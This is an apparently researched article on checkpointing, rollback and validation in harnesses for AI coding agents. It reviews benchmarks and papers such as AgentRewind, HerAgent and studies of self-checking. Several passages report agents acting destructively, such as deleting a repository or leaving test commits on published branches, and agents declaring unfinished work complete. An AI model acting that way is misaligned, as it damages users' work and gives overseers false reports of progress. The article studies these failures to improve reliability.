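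A harness can trigger the restore without a person. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* documents a function, `rewind_files()`, that programs built on Claude Code's software kit could call whenever the validator rejects an attempt. The function doesn't rewind the conversation or undo the creation, moving or deletion of directories. The page describes all changes made by shell commands as untracked, with no exception for files that Claude had already edited. A harness should probably follow this stricter rule and save the project in some other way as well.

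### Saving before each risky command

Another approach treats each command like a database transaction, which either succeeds completely or leaves no trace. The prototype in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) runs harmless commands, such as `ls`, directly and blocks destructive ones, such as `rm -rf /`. Before running any other command, such as `pip install`, it copies the whole workspace. It restores the copy if the command ends with an error code and deletes it otherwise.

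Yan tested ten scenarios, five ordinary and five designed to cause trouble, with 20 attempts in each of four categories. The prototype worked correctly every time. But with only 20 attempts per category, the true failure rate in each could still be as high as about 14%, even if the attempts were independent.

Installing a package took 4.69 seconds without the prototype and 6.51 seconds with it. Yan reports the 1.82-second difference as an overhead of 14.5%, but it is about 39% of 4.69 seconds. Most of the extra time went into copying a 250 MB workspace. The test machine already stored its files on ZFS, so a ZFS snapshot could have avoided nearly all of it.

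The bigger weakness is that the prototype deletes the copy when the command returns an error code of zero, which means only that the command itself reported no problem. If the web shop's agent removed the tax function with a text-editing command, the command would succeed and the prototype would delete the only copy of the working file. The invoice test would fail two steps later, when there was no copy left to restore. A harness that relies on a validator has to keep its checkpoints at least until the validator has run.

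### How often to save

Saving more often takes more time but loses less work when something fails. John W. Young's *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974) gives a formula for the best compromise in long computing jobs that a random failure might interrupt. Young wanted to avoid restarting them from the beginning.

Let *C* be the time needed to save a checkpoint, *T* the time between checkpoints, and *M* the mean time between failures. Saving takes up a fraction *C*/*T* of the running time. A failure strikes, on average, halfway through an interval and destroys *T*/2 of work, and this happens once every *M* seconds. The total fraction of time wasted is therefore roughly

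waste = *C*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*)

Restoring takes time too, but that cost is the same for every interval, so it doesn't affect the choice. The waste is lowest where its derivative with respect to *T* is zero:

−*C*/*T*² + 1/(2*M*) = 0, which gives *T* = √(2*CM*)

With a 2-second checkpoint and a failure every 900 seconds, the best interval is √(2 × 2 × 900) = √3,600 = 60 seconds. The two kinds of waste are then equal:

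| Interval | Time spent saving | Work lost to failures | Total waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 20% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| 60 seconds | 3.3% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| 300 seconds | 0.7% | 16.7% | 17.3% |

A faster checkpoint shortens the interval. If a checkpoint takes 20 milliseconds, about as long as a ZFS snapshot, the formula gives 6 seconds. The median turn in Wu and colleagues' Terminal-Bench recordings lasted 3.34 seconds, so a harness whose filesystem takes snapshots this quickly could reasonably save after every turn or two.

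Saving after a set number of turns is also more practical than saving at timed intervals, because a timed save could happen mid-command and capture a half-written file. For example, Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute, can save a checkpoint every three turns.

Many turns don't need a checkpoint. Wu and colleagues found that 87% of Claude Code's turns on Terminal-Bench changed no files or processes that a restore would need. Another 5% needed only a file snapshot, and 8% needed a snapshot of both files and processes. It is rarely possible to tell which case applies from a command's text, because a command like `python script.py` could do anything. Their system therefore monitors what the operating system does during each turn. It missed no changes in 2,063 turns that they labeled by hand.

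### Why late detection calls for several checkpoints

Young's formula assumes that a failure is noticed at once. This is reasonable when a computer loses power, but in the failed agent runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the median first sign of trouble came about nine steps after the median decisive error. If a harness saved after every step and kept only the latest checkpoint, that checkpoint would typically already contain the error by the time the first sign of trouble appeared.

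Computer scientists have studied the same problem in supercomputers, where a memory fault can silently corrupt a calculation. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, proved that late detection leaves the best interval between checkpoints essentially unchanged if the system keeps every checkpoint. Each error wastes more time when it is detected late, but the extra time doesn't depend on how often the system saves. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) instead finds that when the detection delay is longer than the interval, the best interval rises to just above the delay. This is probably because it assumes the system returns to the most recent checkpoint, which must then be older than the error.

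Storage is limited, so the practical question is how many checkpoints to keep. Suppose detection delays follow an exponential distribution with mean *D*, and the harness keeps the last *k* checkpoints. Aupy and colleagues' model gives an upper limit on the chance that an error is older than all of them:

chance ≤ e^(−(*k* − 1)*T*/*D*)

Nine steps of 20 seconds each would make *D* 180 seconds. With a checkpoint every 60 seconds, the limit is 51% for 3 checkpoints, 5% for 10, and just under 1% for 15.

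Saving more often makes this worse unless the harness also keeps more checkpoints. If it saved one every 6 seconds, it would need to keep 141 to get the same 1%. Aupy and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated ten-day job that kept three checkpoints. When they made saving and restoring ten times faster and shortened the checkpoint interval to match, the risk of having no usable checkpoint rose from 1 in 2,617 to about 1 in 2.

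A harness that keeps old checkpoints must still find one that is sound. It can restore the latest one, run the validator on it, and go back further if it fails. A binary search is quicker. It tests the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the change from pass to fail, and repeats. With 16 checkpoints, this takes about four tests instead of up to 16. Binary search works only if every state after the error also fails the test.

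Running the validator just before saving avoids the search because it identifies which states passed. Checking every state could be slow, so Aupy and colleagues also calculated how often to check. In one of their examples, where a check takes 100 seconds and a save takes 6, the best pattern is one check for every three checkpoints. When a check takes less time than a save, the best pattern can be several checks per checkpoint.

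The last verified checkpoint is guaranteed to be correct only if the check catches every error. A coding agent's test suite doesn't, so a mistake can pass several rounds of tests before a new test exposes it. A harness should therefore keep some older checkpoints that passed the tests, as well as the latest one. Keeping one from each completed piece of work would limit how much work a rollback discards without filling the disk.

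## When does rolling back work better than repairing the current state?

Rolling back tends to work better than repair when a failed attempt has destroyed something the agent cannot rebuild, or when the cause of a failure occurred long before its first symptom. If the mistake is recent and confined to one place, repair is usually better, because a rollback would discard good work to fix a small fault.

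Small faults often disappear without a rollback. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) counted 2,639 cases in which a language model broke a previously passing security check while repairing server and network configuration files. In 36.6% of them, a later repair, usually the next one, made the check pass again. The rest stayed broken, though some presumably broke in the last round, when there was no later repair to fix them.

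### How AgentRewind goes back

AgentRewind saves a checkpoint of the agent's context and files before each decision the model makes. The agent has a shell and two extra tools. One, `backtrack_candidates`, lists up to 80 earlier points, with a summary of what happened after each. The other, `backtrack_commit`, takes the point the agent has chosen and a note to carry back, such as which theory proved false and what to try instead.

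AgentRewind then ends the current process, restores the files, rebuilds the context from its log, and adds the notes from every rewind so far. It doesn't rerun the earlier commands, so a network request sent before the checkpoint doesn't go out twice. The checkpoints cover only files in the workspace, not running processes.

In the experiments, a test program outside the agent's control detects each failure. The agent then receives a description of the failure and a request to decide whether to repair the current state or roll back. The results therefore apply to rollback when a capable model decides when to do it and which checkpoint to use. A harness that rolled back after every failed check might get different results.

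### The MettleBench results

Zhuang and colleagues built a benchmark called MettleBench to test the system. It has 82 engineering tasks adapted from five existing benchmarks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. The agent isn't given the list of requirements. Each time it submits its work, a program checks the requirements in a fixed order and reports only the first one that isn't met. The agent succeeds only if it meets them all, and a run fails after five submissions in a row fail at the same requirement. There is no limit on time, steps or tokens.

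The main comparison used mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness for coding agents. The table shows the share of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

| What happens after a failed submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The agent continues from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| The agent continues, and a monitor can block any action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| The agent restarts from the beginning with a record of earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
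| The agent can rewind (AgentRewind) | 87.8% | 51.2% |

AgentRewind's lead was statistically significant in every comparison except against restarting on GPT-5.4 mini. It also raised GPT-5.4's success rate in two other harnesses, from 58.5% to 81.7% and from 67.1% to 82.9%. The benefit was modest on tasks that an ordinary run finishes quickly and much larger on longer tasks.

The monitor was meant to prevent damage rather than reverse it. A small model with about 4 billion parameters reviewed each command before it ran. GPT-5.4 did far worse with the monitor than without it, probably because the monitor blocked steps that the tasks needed.

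On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the differences were smaller. Of the 89 tasks, continuing solved 70 (78.7%), restarting 63 (70.8%) and rewinding 74 (83.1%). Chance could account for the four-task gap between rewinding and continuing, since on MettleBench, three runs of the same task with the same model and strategy ended differently about a quarter of the time.

In a further experiment, Zhuang and colleagues compared continuing with rewinding from identical starting points. They took 50 runs that had got stuck while continuing, copied the context and files of each, and resumed every run twice. Both copies received a message that the run had failed repeatedly and needed a different approach, but only one copy could rewind. Continuing rescued 4 of the 50 runs (8%), and rewinding rescued 15 (30%). The sample somewhat favors rewinding because it includes only runs in which continuing had already failed.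 With rewinding, 35 of the 50 runs still stayed stuck, although the agent could rewind any number of times.

### The overwritten Astropy files

One MettleBench task shows how each strategy can fail. The agent, running on GPT-5.4 mini, had to repair the code that the Python astronomy library Astropy uses to handle FITS, a file format for astronomical images. It also had to generate a catalog of image files. Six of the files were deliberately malformed to test that the library rejects bad input, and the agent had to leave them unchanged.

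The continuing agent repaired the library correctly, then ran the catalog generator in the wrong mode, which overwrote the six malformed files with valid images. The agent noticed and made new malformed files, which the library correctly rejected. But their contents didn't match the originals, and the agent could find no copies of those. The run ended with nine of the ten requirements met.

The restarting agent restarted 26 times, and each restart restored the original files but also erased its library repairs. Some attempts failed because they damaged the malformed files again, and others because they left out a changelog entry or part of a required record. The last attempt met eight requirements before its first failure.

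The agent with AgentRewind made the same mistake with the generator. It then rolled back to just before it had run the generator, which kept the library repairs and restored the six files. Its note recorded what the wrong setting had done. It reran the generator with the correct setting and met all ten requirements.

Forward repair could not have worked here without another copy of the files. Restarting could have worked, but only if the agent got everything right in a single attempt. If a task has ten stages and the agent completes each correctly 90% of the time, it completes all ten without a mistake in about 35% of attempts (0.9¹⁰). An agent that can keep the finished stages has to repeat only the one that failed.

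### Why half a rollback can be worse than none

Zhuang and colleagues also removed one part of AgentRewind at a time, again with GPT-5.4 on MettleBench:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Files restored and note added, but context left as it was | 65.9% |
| No rewinding at all (continuing) | 62.2% |
| Files and context restored, but no note | 51.2% |
| Context restored and note added, but files left as they were | 43.9% |

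Two of the partial versions did worse than no rollback. Rolling back only the context leaves the agent with an incorrect memory of its files. In the web shop example, it would remember `prices.py` as it was at step 3, but the file on disk would still lack the tax function, and two other files would still contain workarounds for the missing code.

If the files and context are both rolled back and the agent gets no note about the failed attempt, it is likely to repeat its mistake. The experiment probably exaggerates this effect, because the researchers set the model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most probable next word every time. At a higher temperature, the model would vary more between attempts.

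The version that restores files but keeps the agent's context resembles a simple harness that runs `git reset` and gives the agent a note about what went wrong. It completed only about three more tasks than continuing without a rollback. The leftover context seems to mislead the agent even when a note explains the failure. Program-Agent avoids this by starting a fresh session with a short diagnostic.

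### Does the benchmark favor rewinding?

MettleBench probably makes rewinding look more useful than it would be in everyday programming. Many of its tasks' operations destroy information, such as deleting a database column, rewriting a project's Git history, or regenerating a file over its own source. Zhuang and colleagues also included a task only if a trial run failed when it ignored the dependencies between the task's requirements, which favors tasks where doing things in the wrong order has lasting consequences.

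In one task, for example, several colleagues' unfinished work survives only as Git commits that no branch points to, and the same repository also contains committed passwords. The agent has to recover the work and remove every trace of the passwords. If it purges the passwords first, Git also deletes the commits that hold the unfinished work. Rewinding the workspace completely reverses this mistake, which even the best forward repair cannot do. The hidden checklist makes such mistakes more likely, because the agent may not learn of a requirement until it has made that requirement impossible to meet.

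However, programmers perform all these operations in ordinary work, and the benchmark doesn't require rewinding. Every task has a reference solution that never rewinds, and for at least 70 of the 82 tasks, at least one of the seven models tested could solve the task by continuing.

Rewinding beat continuing by 25.6 percentage points on MettleBench but by only 4.4 on Terminal-Bench, which was not designed around recovery. GPT-5.4 had less room to improve on Terminal-Bench, but rewinding also removed a smaller share of the failures there, about a fifth compared with two thirds on MettleBench. The Terminal-Bench result seems a better guide for tasks where mistakes are easy to reverse.

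### When a fresh start works better

Going back partway can also do worse than starting over. *Returning to Development States* (Graviet and Shah, 2026) compared the two under a fixed budget of one million tokens. The restarting agent made three independent attempts. The other agent made one attempt while saving snapshots of the whole sandbox, then used the remaining tokens for up to two new attempts from promising snapshots. Both used Claude Haiku 4.5, an inexpensive model, and ran five trials on each of five Terminal-Bench tasks. Restarting succeeded in 17 of the 25 trials, and returning to snapshots succeeded in 6.

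Graviet works for Daytona, the company whose snapshots the experiment used, and the researchers fixed the tasks and procedure before examining the final comparison. The result is therefore unlikely to reflect a bias toward restarting, but it comes from only five tasks and one model.

Graviet and Shah give several reasons for the poor result. The first attempt used up tokens that the later ones needed. The new agent started with the previous agent's machine state but not its understanding, so it had to work out again how to run the tests and what the previous agent had been doing. In one case, an agent that started from a snapshot used about 190,000 tokens, while a successful fresh attempt needed about 90,000. Snapshots also preserved mistakes, and when one contained a plausible but wrong solution, the new agent usually kept editing it instead of reconsidering the approach.

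The method chose snapshots by signs of activity, such as edited files and test runs. It didn't require them to pass a validator, so a "promising" state could already contain the error that made the attempt fail. A known-good checkpoint reduces this risk. AgentRewind doesn't validate its checkpoints either, but its agent chooses one after seeing how the attempt failed, and returns to it with its earlier context and a note. These differences could explain why rewinding beat restarting in one study and lost in the other, although the models, tasks and budgets differed too.

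Snapshots did much better when the useful progress took a lot of work to recreate. Graviet and Shah built a task around a warehouse database stored outside the Git repository, saved the machine's state partway through, and gave each new agent 200,000 tokens to finish. Agents that started from the full snapshot succeeded in four of five trials. Those that started over, or received only the changed source code, failed all five. In the one failed snapshot trial, the agent had the database but overlooked a remaining step and declared the task complete.

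### When the agent doesn't know that it should go back

An agent that controls its own rollback can use it only if it realizes that something is wrong. On MettleBench, the agent learns this when its submission fails, but in ordinary use it can break working code and continue without noticing.

In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 914 failures on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports, in which the agent had edited the right functions but produced a wrong fix. In 29.1% of the failures, the agent edited the right file at least three times, but none of those edits closely resembled the correct fix. In another 10.6% (97 runs), it wrote something close to the correct fix and later overwrote or damaged it. The researchers call the two patterns together "coherence collapse".

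In one of the 97 runs, the agent was fixing a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. Django added a check on the length of a text field even when the field had no maximum length. At turn 34, the agent added the missing condition, exactly as Django's developers had. Fourteen steps later, it tried to make the same fix again with a larger block of code and accidentally deleted a neighboring line that set another property of the field. The agent's final answer did not include the correct fix.

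A harness that ran the right tests after turn 34 could have saved that version and restored it at the end. Kim and colleagues ran the full test suite on the intermediate edits from the five runs where those edits exactly matched the official fix, and all five passed. They did not rerun the agents with checkpoints, so the result shows that the tests would have accepted the correct versions, but not how an agent would behave if a harness saved and restored its work.

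The potential benefit also looks limited. Another 25 runs came close to the official fix, so Kim and colleagues estimate that at most 30 of the 97 could be recovered, or about 3% of the 914 failures. Testing after every relevant edit could require 10 to 40 times as many test runs, and the harness would need a test that detects the original bug. SWE-bench has one because it takes its tests from the developers' own fix, but a user reporting a new bug often has none.

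*Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (Li, Li et al., 2026) describes a system in which the environment triggers rollback. A language model repeatedly edits the program that controls another agent, trying to help that agent solve tasks it has failed. From time to time, the system runs the edited program on 50 held-out tasks. If it solves fewer than the last accepted version did, the system restores that version and discards every edit since, and the model cannot override this.

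They tested the gate on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult search questions, by running ten rounds of editing with it and ten without. Without the gate, the success rate on held-out tasks rose to 30% and then fell to 16%, as later edits damaged earlier improvements. With the gate, the program kept its best result. On 50 final tasks, the version developed with the gate solved 36%, compared with 22% for the version developed without it.

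Each version comes from a single series of edits, and the final difference is only seven tasks, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The experiment also rolls back the agent's own program, not a task's workspace. Still, the situation resembles a coding agent fixing a list of bugs in one repository. Each fix may appear to solve its own bug, so the agent has no reason to undo it, and only testing everything else reveals the damage.

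### How far to go back

A rollback has to return to a state from before the cause of the failure, but going back further than necessary discards good work. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in environment setup, the job of installing everything an unfamiliar project needs to run.

They give the example of DataHub, a project with a web interface. An agent successfully installs version 17 of Node, a program that runs JavaScript. Seven commands later the interface fails to start, because its build tool relies on an old hashing method that Node 17 no longer supports. Undoing the last command would leave the wrong version of Node in place. Starting over would fix that but also throw away the system packages, which were fine.

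HerAgent divides the setup into blocks by function, such as system packages, language runtimes, project dependencies and test tools. Each block has its own check, and HerAgent saves the container after the check passes. If a block fails, recovery proceeds as follows:

1. The agent tries a fix in the running container.
2. If the fix works, HerAgent writes it into the block's script.
3. HerAgent restores the checkpoint from before the block and runs the revised script. It accepts the repair only if the block now passes.
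4. If local repairs keep failing, a language model reads the logs and identifies an earlier block as the likely cause. HerAgent returns to the checkpoint before that block and continues from there.

At the end, HerAgent runs all the scripts in a clean container to confirm that they work without any leftovers from the repairs.

Li and colleagues compared this design with several alternatives on 54 projects, using GPT-5.4. They counted a project as a success if at least one of three runs produced a working setup.

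| Unit of work | Response to a failure | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Functional block | Repair the block and rerun it from a checkpoint, or go back further | 90.7% |
| Single command | Repair the current state and add the fix to the script | 77.8% |
| Functional block | Write the whole block again | 74.1% |
| Single command | Roll back by command | 53.7% |
| Arbitrary chunk of the script | Same as in the first row | 48.1% |
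| Whole script | Write the whole script again | 46.3% |

When agents worked one command at a time, forward repair beat rollback by 24 percentage points. A short rollback removes the command that failed but often leaves the earlier command that caused the failure, so the agent runs into the same problem again. Rolling back all the way did even worse, because each new script could fix the old error and introduce another elsewhere.

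The position of the checkpoints mattered as much as the distance between them. The version with arbitrary chunks split the script into eight pieces regardless of function, and it succeeded barely half as often as the full system. A chunk that ends halfway through installing a language runtime has no natural test, so its checkpoint is weak evidence that the work so far is sound. For the web shop, this suggests saving after a finished change, such as a working discount calculation, and not only after a fixed number of steps.

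Full HerAgent took 21 minutes per project on average and cost $0.31, while command-by-command repair took 5 minutes and cost $0.17. The cheaper method might be better when a person can easily finish the remaining cases.

HerAgent rarely needed to return to an earlier block. It did so on 20 projects across four benchmarks, and 14 of those projects succeeded. In one, a command-line tool for the Cassandra database failed in the fifth block. HerAgent traced the problem to the third block, went back to the checkpoint before it, replaced a faulty driver installation, and reran the later blocks. On the three benchmarks with reported times, such rollbacks averaged 10 to 38 minutes, compared with 0.6 to 4.9 minutes for local repairs.

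The number of failed repairs can indicate when to roll back further. On the largest benchmark, successful projects averaged 2.1 local repairs and failed ones averaged 7.2. A long series of repairs suggests that the agent is treating a symptom, although some of the failed projects may have been harder.

A rollback can also be invalid if later work depends on the part it undoes. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that finds a meeting time and then sends invitations. If the calendar data turn out to be old, the assistant could restore and rerun only the first subtask, but the invitations would still show the old time. DART therefore restores a single subtask only if no completed later work has used its result. Otherwise it blocks the partial rollback and reruns the whole task.

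A harness that restores the entire workspace mostly avoids this problem within the files, because it discards the dependent work too. The risk returns if it restores only some files. In the web shop, if the harness returns `prices.py` to its state before the discount codes but keeps a newer checkout page, the page could call a discount function that no longer exists.

### A break-even rule

A simple calculation shows how much more an attempt with rollback can cost than a forward repair and still be worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *c* its cost, with the subscript R for rollback and F for forward repair. If attempts are independent and the agent keeps trying until one succeeds, it needs 1/*p* attempts on average, at a total cost of *c*/*p*. Rollback is cheaper when

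*c*_R / *p*_R < *c*_F / *p*_F, which is the same as *c*_R / *c*_F < *p*_R / *p*_F

In the experiment with 50 stuck runs, the success rate was 30% with rollback and 8% with forward repair. Rollback is therefore more efficient unless an attempt uses more than 3.75 times (0.30/0.08) the resources of a forward repair. Those resources include what it takes to restore the checkpoint and redo any good work that the rollback discarded. For example, if a forward repair takes 10 minutes, an attempt with rollback can take up to 37.5 minutes. If the new attempt itself takes 10 minutes, 27.5 minutes remain for restoring the checkpoint and redoing lost work.

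Redoing work may take less time than doing it originally did. *RippleCP* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) simulated failures on 12 bug-fixing tasks and had an agent recover from either a newer or an older state. Recovering from one checkpoint instead of starting over saved 100 seconds, although the work it preserved had originally taken 156.5 seconds. A second checkpoint one step later preserved another 41.8 seconds of work but saved no measurable additional time. The agent didn't repeat its old steps exactly, so the original duration was a poor guide to how long redoing the work would take. However, these runs had only three or four large steps, with most of the work in the first. A long compilation or download would probably take just as long the second time.

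The figure of 3.75 is only a rough guide. It is based on 4 and 15 successes. If the two groups are treated as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.3 to 10.5. Each "attempt" was also a whole resumed run with unlimited rewinds, so its cost must include all of them. Zhuang and colleagues report no token costs, so we cannot tell whether AgentRewind met the threshold. The rule also assumes that a failed attempt does no additional damage and that the chance of success stays the same across attempts.

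The last assumption is the least realistic, because every failed repair is evidence that the next one will fail too. Suppose that half of all failures have a local cause, which each repair fixes with a probability of 60%, and half have an earlier cause, which each repair fixes with a probability of only 5%. Suppose also that an attempt with rollback succeeds half the time in either case. These numbers are invented, but they show how the threshold changes:

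| Repairs that have already failed | Chance that the next repair works | Rollback pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 1.5 times as much |
| 1 | 21% | 2.3 times as much |
| 2 | 13% | 3.8 times as much |

If an attempt with rollback uses three times as many resources as a repair, the harness should allow two repairs and then restore the checkpoint. If the repairs might destroy data, it should restore the checkpoint sooner.

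## Does a separate validator find more errors than the agent checking its own work?

A separate validator usually catches some errors that the agent misses, but it misses many too. In the main experiment on this question, review by a second model raised average success rates by about 4 to 10 percentage points, and most forms of self-checking raised them by less. The benefit varied a lot between models, and it is still unclear which kind of separation produces it.

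Doubts about self-checking go back to models that had no tools. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer, and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school math problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. When the researchers used the answer key to stop the process at a correct answer, GPT-4's accuracy on the math problems rose to 97.5%. The models could fix some wrong answers, but they couldn't identify which answers were wrong, so they also changed correct answers to incorrect ones.

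Those models are more than three years old, and they could check their answers only against their own reasoning. A coding agent also gets outside information by compiling and running its program, although it still chooses its own tests.

### How often an agent's own check is wrong

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* measured how reliable these checks were for ten models. Each model attempted the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 three times, in a simple harness that didn't tell it to check its work. Three language models, including one of the ten, read each run, marked the point where the agent first had a complete solution, and recorded the result of the agent's first check of that solution. The researchers then rebuilt the workspace as it was at that point and ran the official tests on it.

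The agents checked their first complete solution in 99.5% of cases. The table shows the results of those checks for three of the models and the average for all ten.

| | Average of ten | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First complete solution was correct | 31.9% | 12.0% | 49.2% | 49.2% |
| Check exposed an error, if there was one | 61.4% | 69.8% | 49.6% | 57.8% |
| Solution was correct, if the check found no error | 51.5% | 29.8% | 64.2% | 67.3% |
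| Agent fixed an error that the check exposed | 49.4% | 23.7% | 75.5% | 71.2% |
| Final solution was correct | 57.3% | 26.6% | 78.7% | 77.5% |

When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time, but only about half of the solutions that passed were correct.

This is partly because most first solutions were wrong. Let *a* be the share of solutions that are correct, *d* the chance that the check exposes an error in a wrong one, and *s* the chance that it passes a correct one. Then

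chance that a passed solution is correct = *as* / (*as* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*))

The averages in the study are *a* = 0.319, *d* = 0.614 and *s* = 0.903, so 52% of the solutions that pass the check are correct. If 90% of all solutions had been correct, 95% of those that passed the same check would be correct. A pass on an agent's own tests is therefore good evidence that it has done an easy task correctly, but weak evidence on a hard task.

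GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 found a smaller share of their own errors than the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B did. Their errors were probably subtler, since strong models make fewer obvious mistakes, such as writing code that doesn't compile. But they were about three times as likely to fix the errors they found.

The detection rate can overstate what agents notice, since it counts an error as exposed if the output plainly showed it, even when the agent missed it at first. It can also understate what they catch, because it covers only the first round of checks and agents may have caught other errors later. Average success rose from 32% to 57% between the first complete solution and the end of the run, so the work agents do after a first solution clearly helps a lot. A separate validator has to find the errors that remain after that work.

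### Seventeen ways to add a check

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* compared ways of adding checks to what the agent already does unprompted. It tested 17 designs with seven models, including Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K2.7-Code. The task sets were small: 31 tasks from Terminal-Bench and about 30 from SWE-bench Verified, with three trials each. The designs fall into four layers:

- **Initial instructions** tell the agent at the start to run its finished work and fix what is wrong.
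- **Reminders** repeat this during the task, up to four times. Without them, agents ran a recognizable check after only 6–14% of their editing turns before editing again.
- **Completion gates** send a message when the agent tries to stop. Some ask it to reread or run its work. Others tell it that an automated check has found the task incomplete, although no check has taken place.
- **Independent review** brings in a critic, which is a validator that is itself a language model working in its own context. The critic lists the task's requirements, runs the program to test each one, and reports any that the work doesn't meet.

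After one message from a completion gate or one objection from the critic, the harness accepts whatever the agent delivers next, even if the work is still bad. No design uses rollback, so the agent corrects errors by editing the current workspace instead of restoring an earlier state.

The table shows the range of average results within each layer. Changes are in percentage points, and costs are multiples of the same agent's cost without the addition.

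| Layer | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | Cost on Terminal-Bench | Cost on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03–1.08× | 0.93–0.94× |
| Reminders | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90–1.12× | 0.85–0.89× |
| Completion gates | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | up to 1.76× | up to 1.56× |
| Independent review | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25× | 1.00–1.04× |

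The eight completion gates raised success by an average of 3.6 points on Terminal-Bench and 2.6 on SWE-bench. The four critic designs raised it by an average of 7.7 and 5.4 points, respectively.

The best completion gate nearly matched the best critic on SWE-bench, at about one and a half times the cost. It told the agent that its work was incomplete either when the agent stopped or when 80% of the time had passed. These automatic rejections are expensive because the main agent keeps working, typically for another 12 to 19 steps, compared with 4 to 6 when the message only asked it to look over its changes. The critic also costs less because all seven models used Qwen3.7-Plus as their critic, at less than a quarter of Qwen3.7-Max's price per token.

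These averages are less certain than their decimal places suggest. Each model made about 90 runs per design on each benchmark. If those runs were independent, chance alone could shift one model's result by about 14 points in either direction, and the seven-model average by about 5. Nearly all the designs are also compared with the same set of baseline runs. All 17 beat the baseline on average on Terminal-Bench, which may be because every design helps or because the baseline runs scored slightly low by chance. A low baseline would inflate the gains of critics and self-checks equally, so the difference between the two is more reliable than either gain alone.

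### Some models gain much more than others

The next table averages the study's results over the eight completion gates and the four critic designs.

| Model | Terminal-Bench: gates | Terminal-Bench: critic | SWE-bench: gates | SWE-bench: critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | +9.1 | +14.9 | −0.3 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | +9.8 | +10.4 | +0.3 | +4.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0 | +4.5 | +4.2 | +2.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +8.5 | +9.2 | +0.3 | +4.6 |
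| DeepSeek V4-Flash | −0.3 | +3.0 | +6.2 | 0.0 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | −3.3 | +4.2 | −1.3 | +17.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | +2.1 | +7.9 | +8.9 | +9.2 |

On Terminal-Bench, the critic did better than self-checking for all seven models, though the difference was under a point for Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On SWE-bench, the critic's advantage comes almost entirely from Kimi-K2.7-Code. Without that model, the critics' average gain is 3.5 points and the gates' is 3.2. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Flash did better on SWE-bench when they checked their own work.

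A third benchmark's averages also hide a large difference between models. People compared results on 18 visual tasks, such as building a playable game, without knowing which design had produced them. Averaged across all seven models, the designs with a critic had a net preference (wins minus losses) of 13 to 24 points over the baseline, while the three self-checking designs scored between −3 and +3. But the critic designs scored between +71 and +92 with Qwen3.8-Max and averaged only about +4 to +13 with the other six models.

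### What a critic adds, and what more self-testing can break

In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent must rewrite a COBOL program in Python with identical output files. Qwen3.7-Max compared the two programs on some valid and invalid transactions, and when the files matched, it declared the task done. The critic then tried a transaction that pushed an account balance below zero. The COBOL program dropped the minus sign because its balance field has no place for one, but the Python version wrote it, which made the record one character too long. The agent reproduced the mismatch, fixed the formatting and passed the official tests. In the baseline run, the same model stopped after its own comparisons and failed.

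The critic contributed one good test case, and an agent can sometimes think of such a case itself. In another task, MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a pattern that finds dates in log lines containing an IP address, and it assumed that the date always comes after the address. A critic found the mistake by testing a line with the date first. In a separate run with no critic, the harness told the agent that an automated check had found its work incomplete, although no check had taken place. The agent ran 26 more tests, which all passed, then tried a line with the date first and found the same mistake.

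More self-testing can also ruin finished work. In the Git-server run described earlier, Kimi-K2.7-Code pushed test commits to the branches that the server was publishing and never removed them. On the same task, Qwen3.7-Max was told at the start to test its work. It deleted the whole repository to prepare for a fresh test, including the script that publishes each new commit, and the server it rebuilt failed. Both models passed this task in baseline runs without the extra request to test. Running the extra tests on a copy would have prevented both failures.

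### How much of one product's reliability comes from its validator

In *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, Dastidar (2026) tried to separate the effect of checking from that of the rest of the harness. The study tested Leni, a commercial AI analyst made by the company Dastidar founded, on 400 spreadsheet tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 alone solved 80.25% of them, according to a public leaderboard. With Leni's instructions and tools, which include a prompt to check its own work, the same model solved 89.75%. Adding the separate validator raised this to 91.25%, a gain of six tasks. Most of the improvement therefore came from the rest of the harness.

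The validator recalculates the finished workbook in LibreOffice, and a small model trained for this job compares the resulting values with the user's request. The validator ran on 397 tasks, 40 of which contained errors. It flagged 8 of those 40 workbooks and no correct ones, and the agent repaired 6 of the 8. The validator missed the other 32.

If a validator raises no false alarms, its benefit is easy to calculate:

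gain = (1 − *p*) × *c* × *r*

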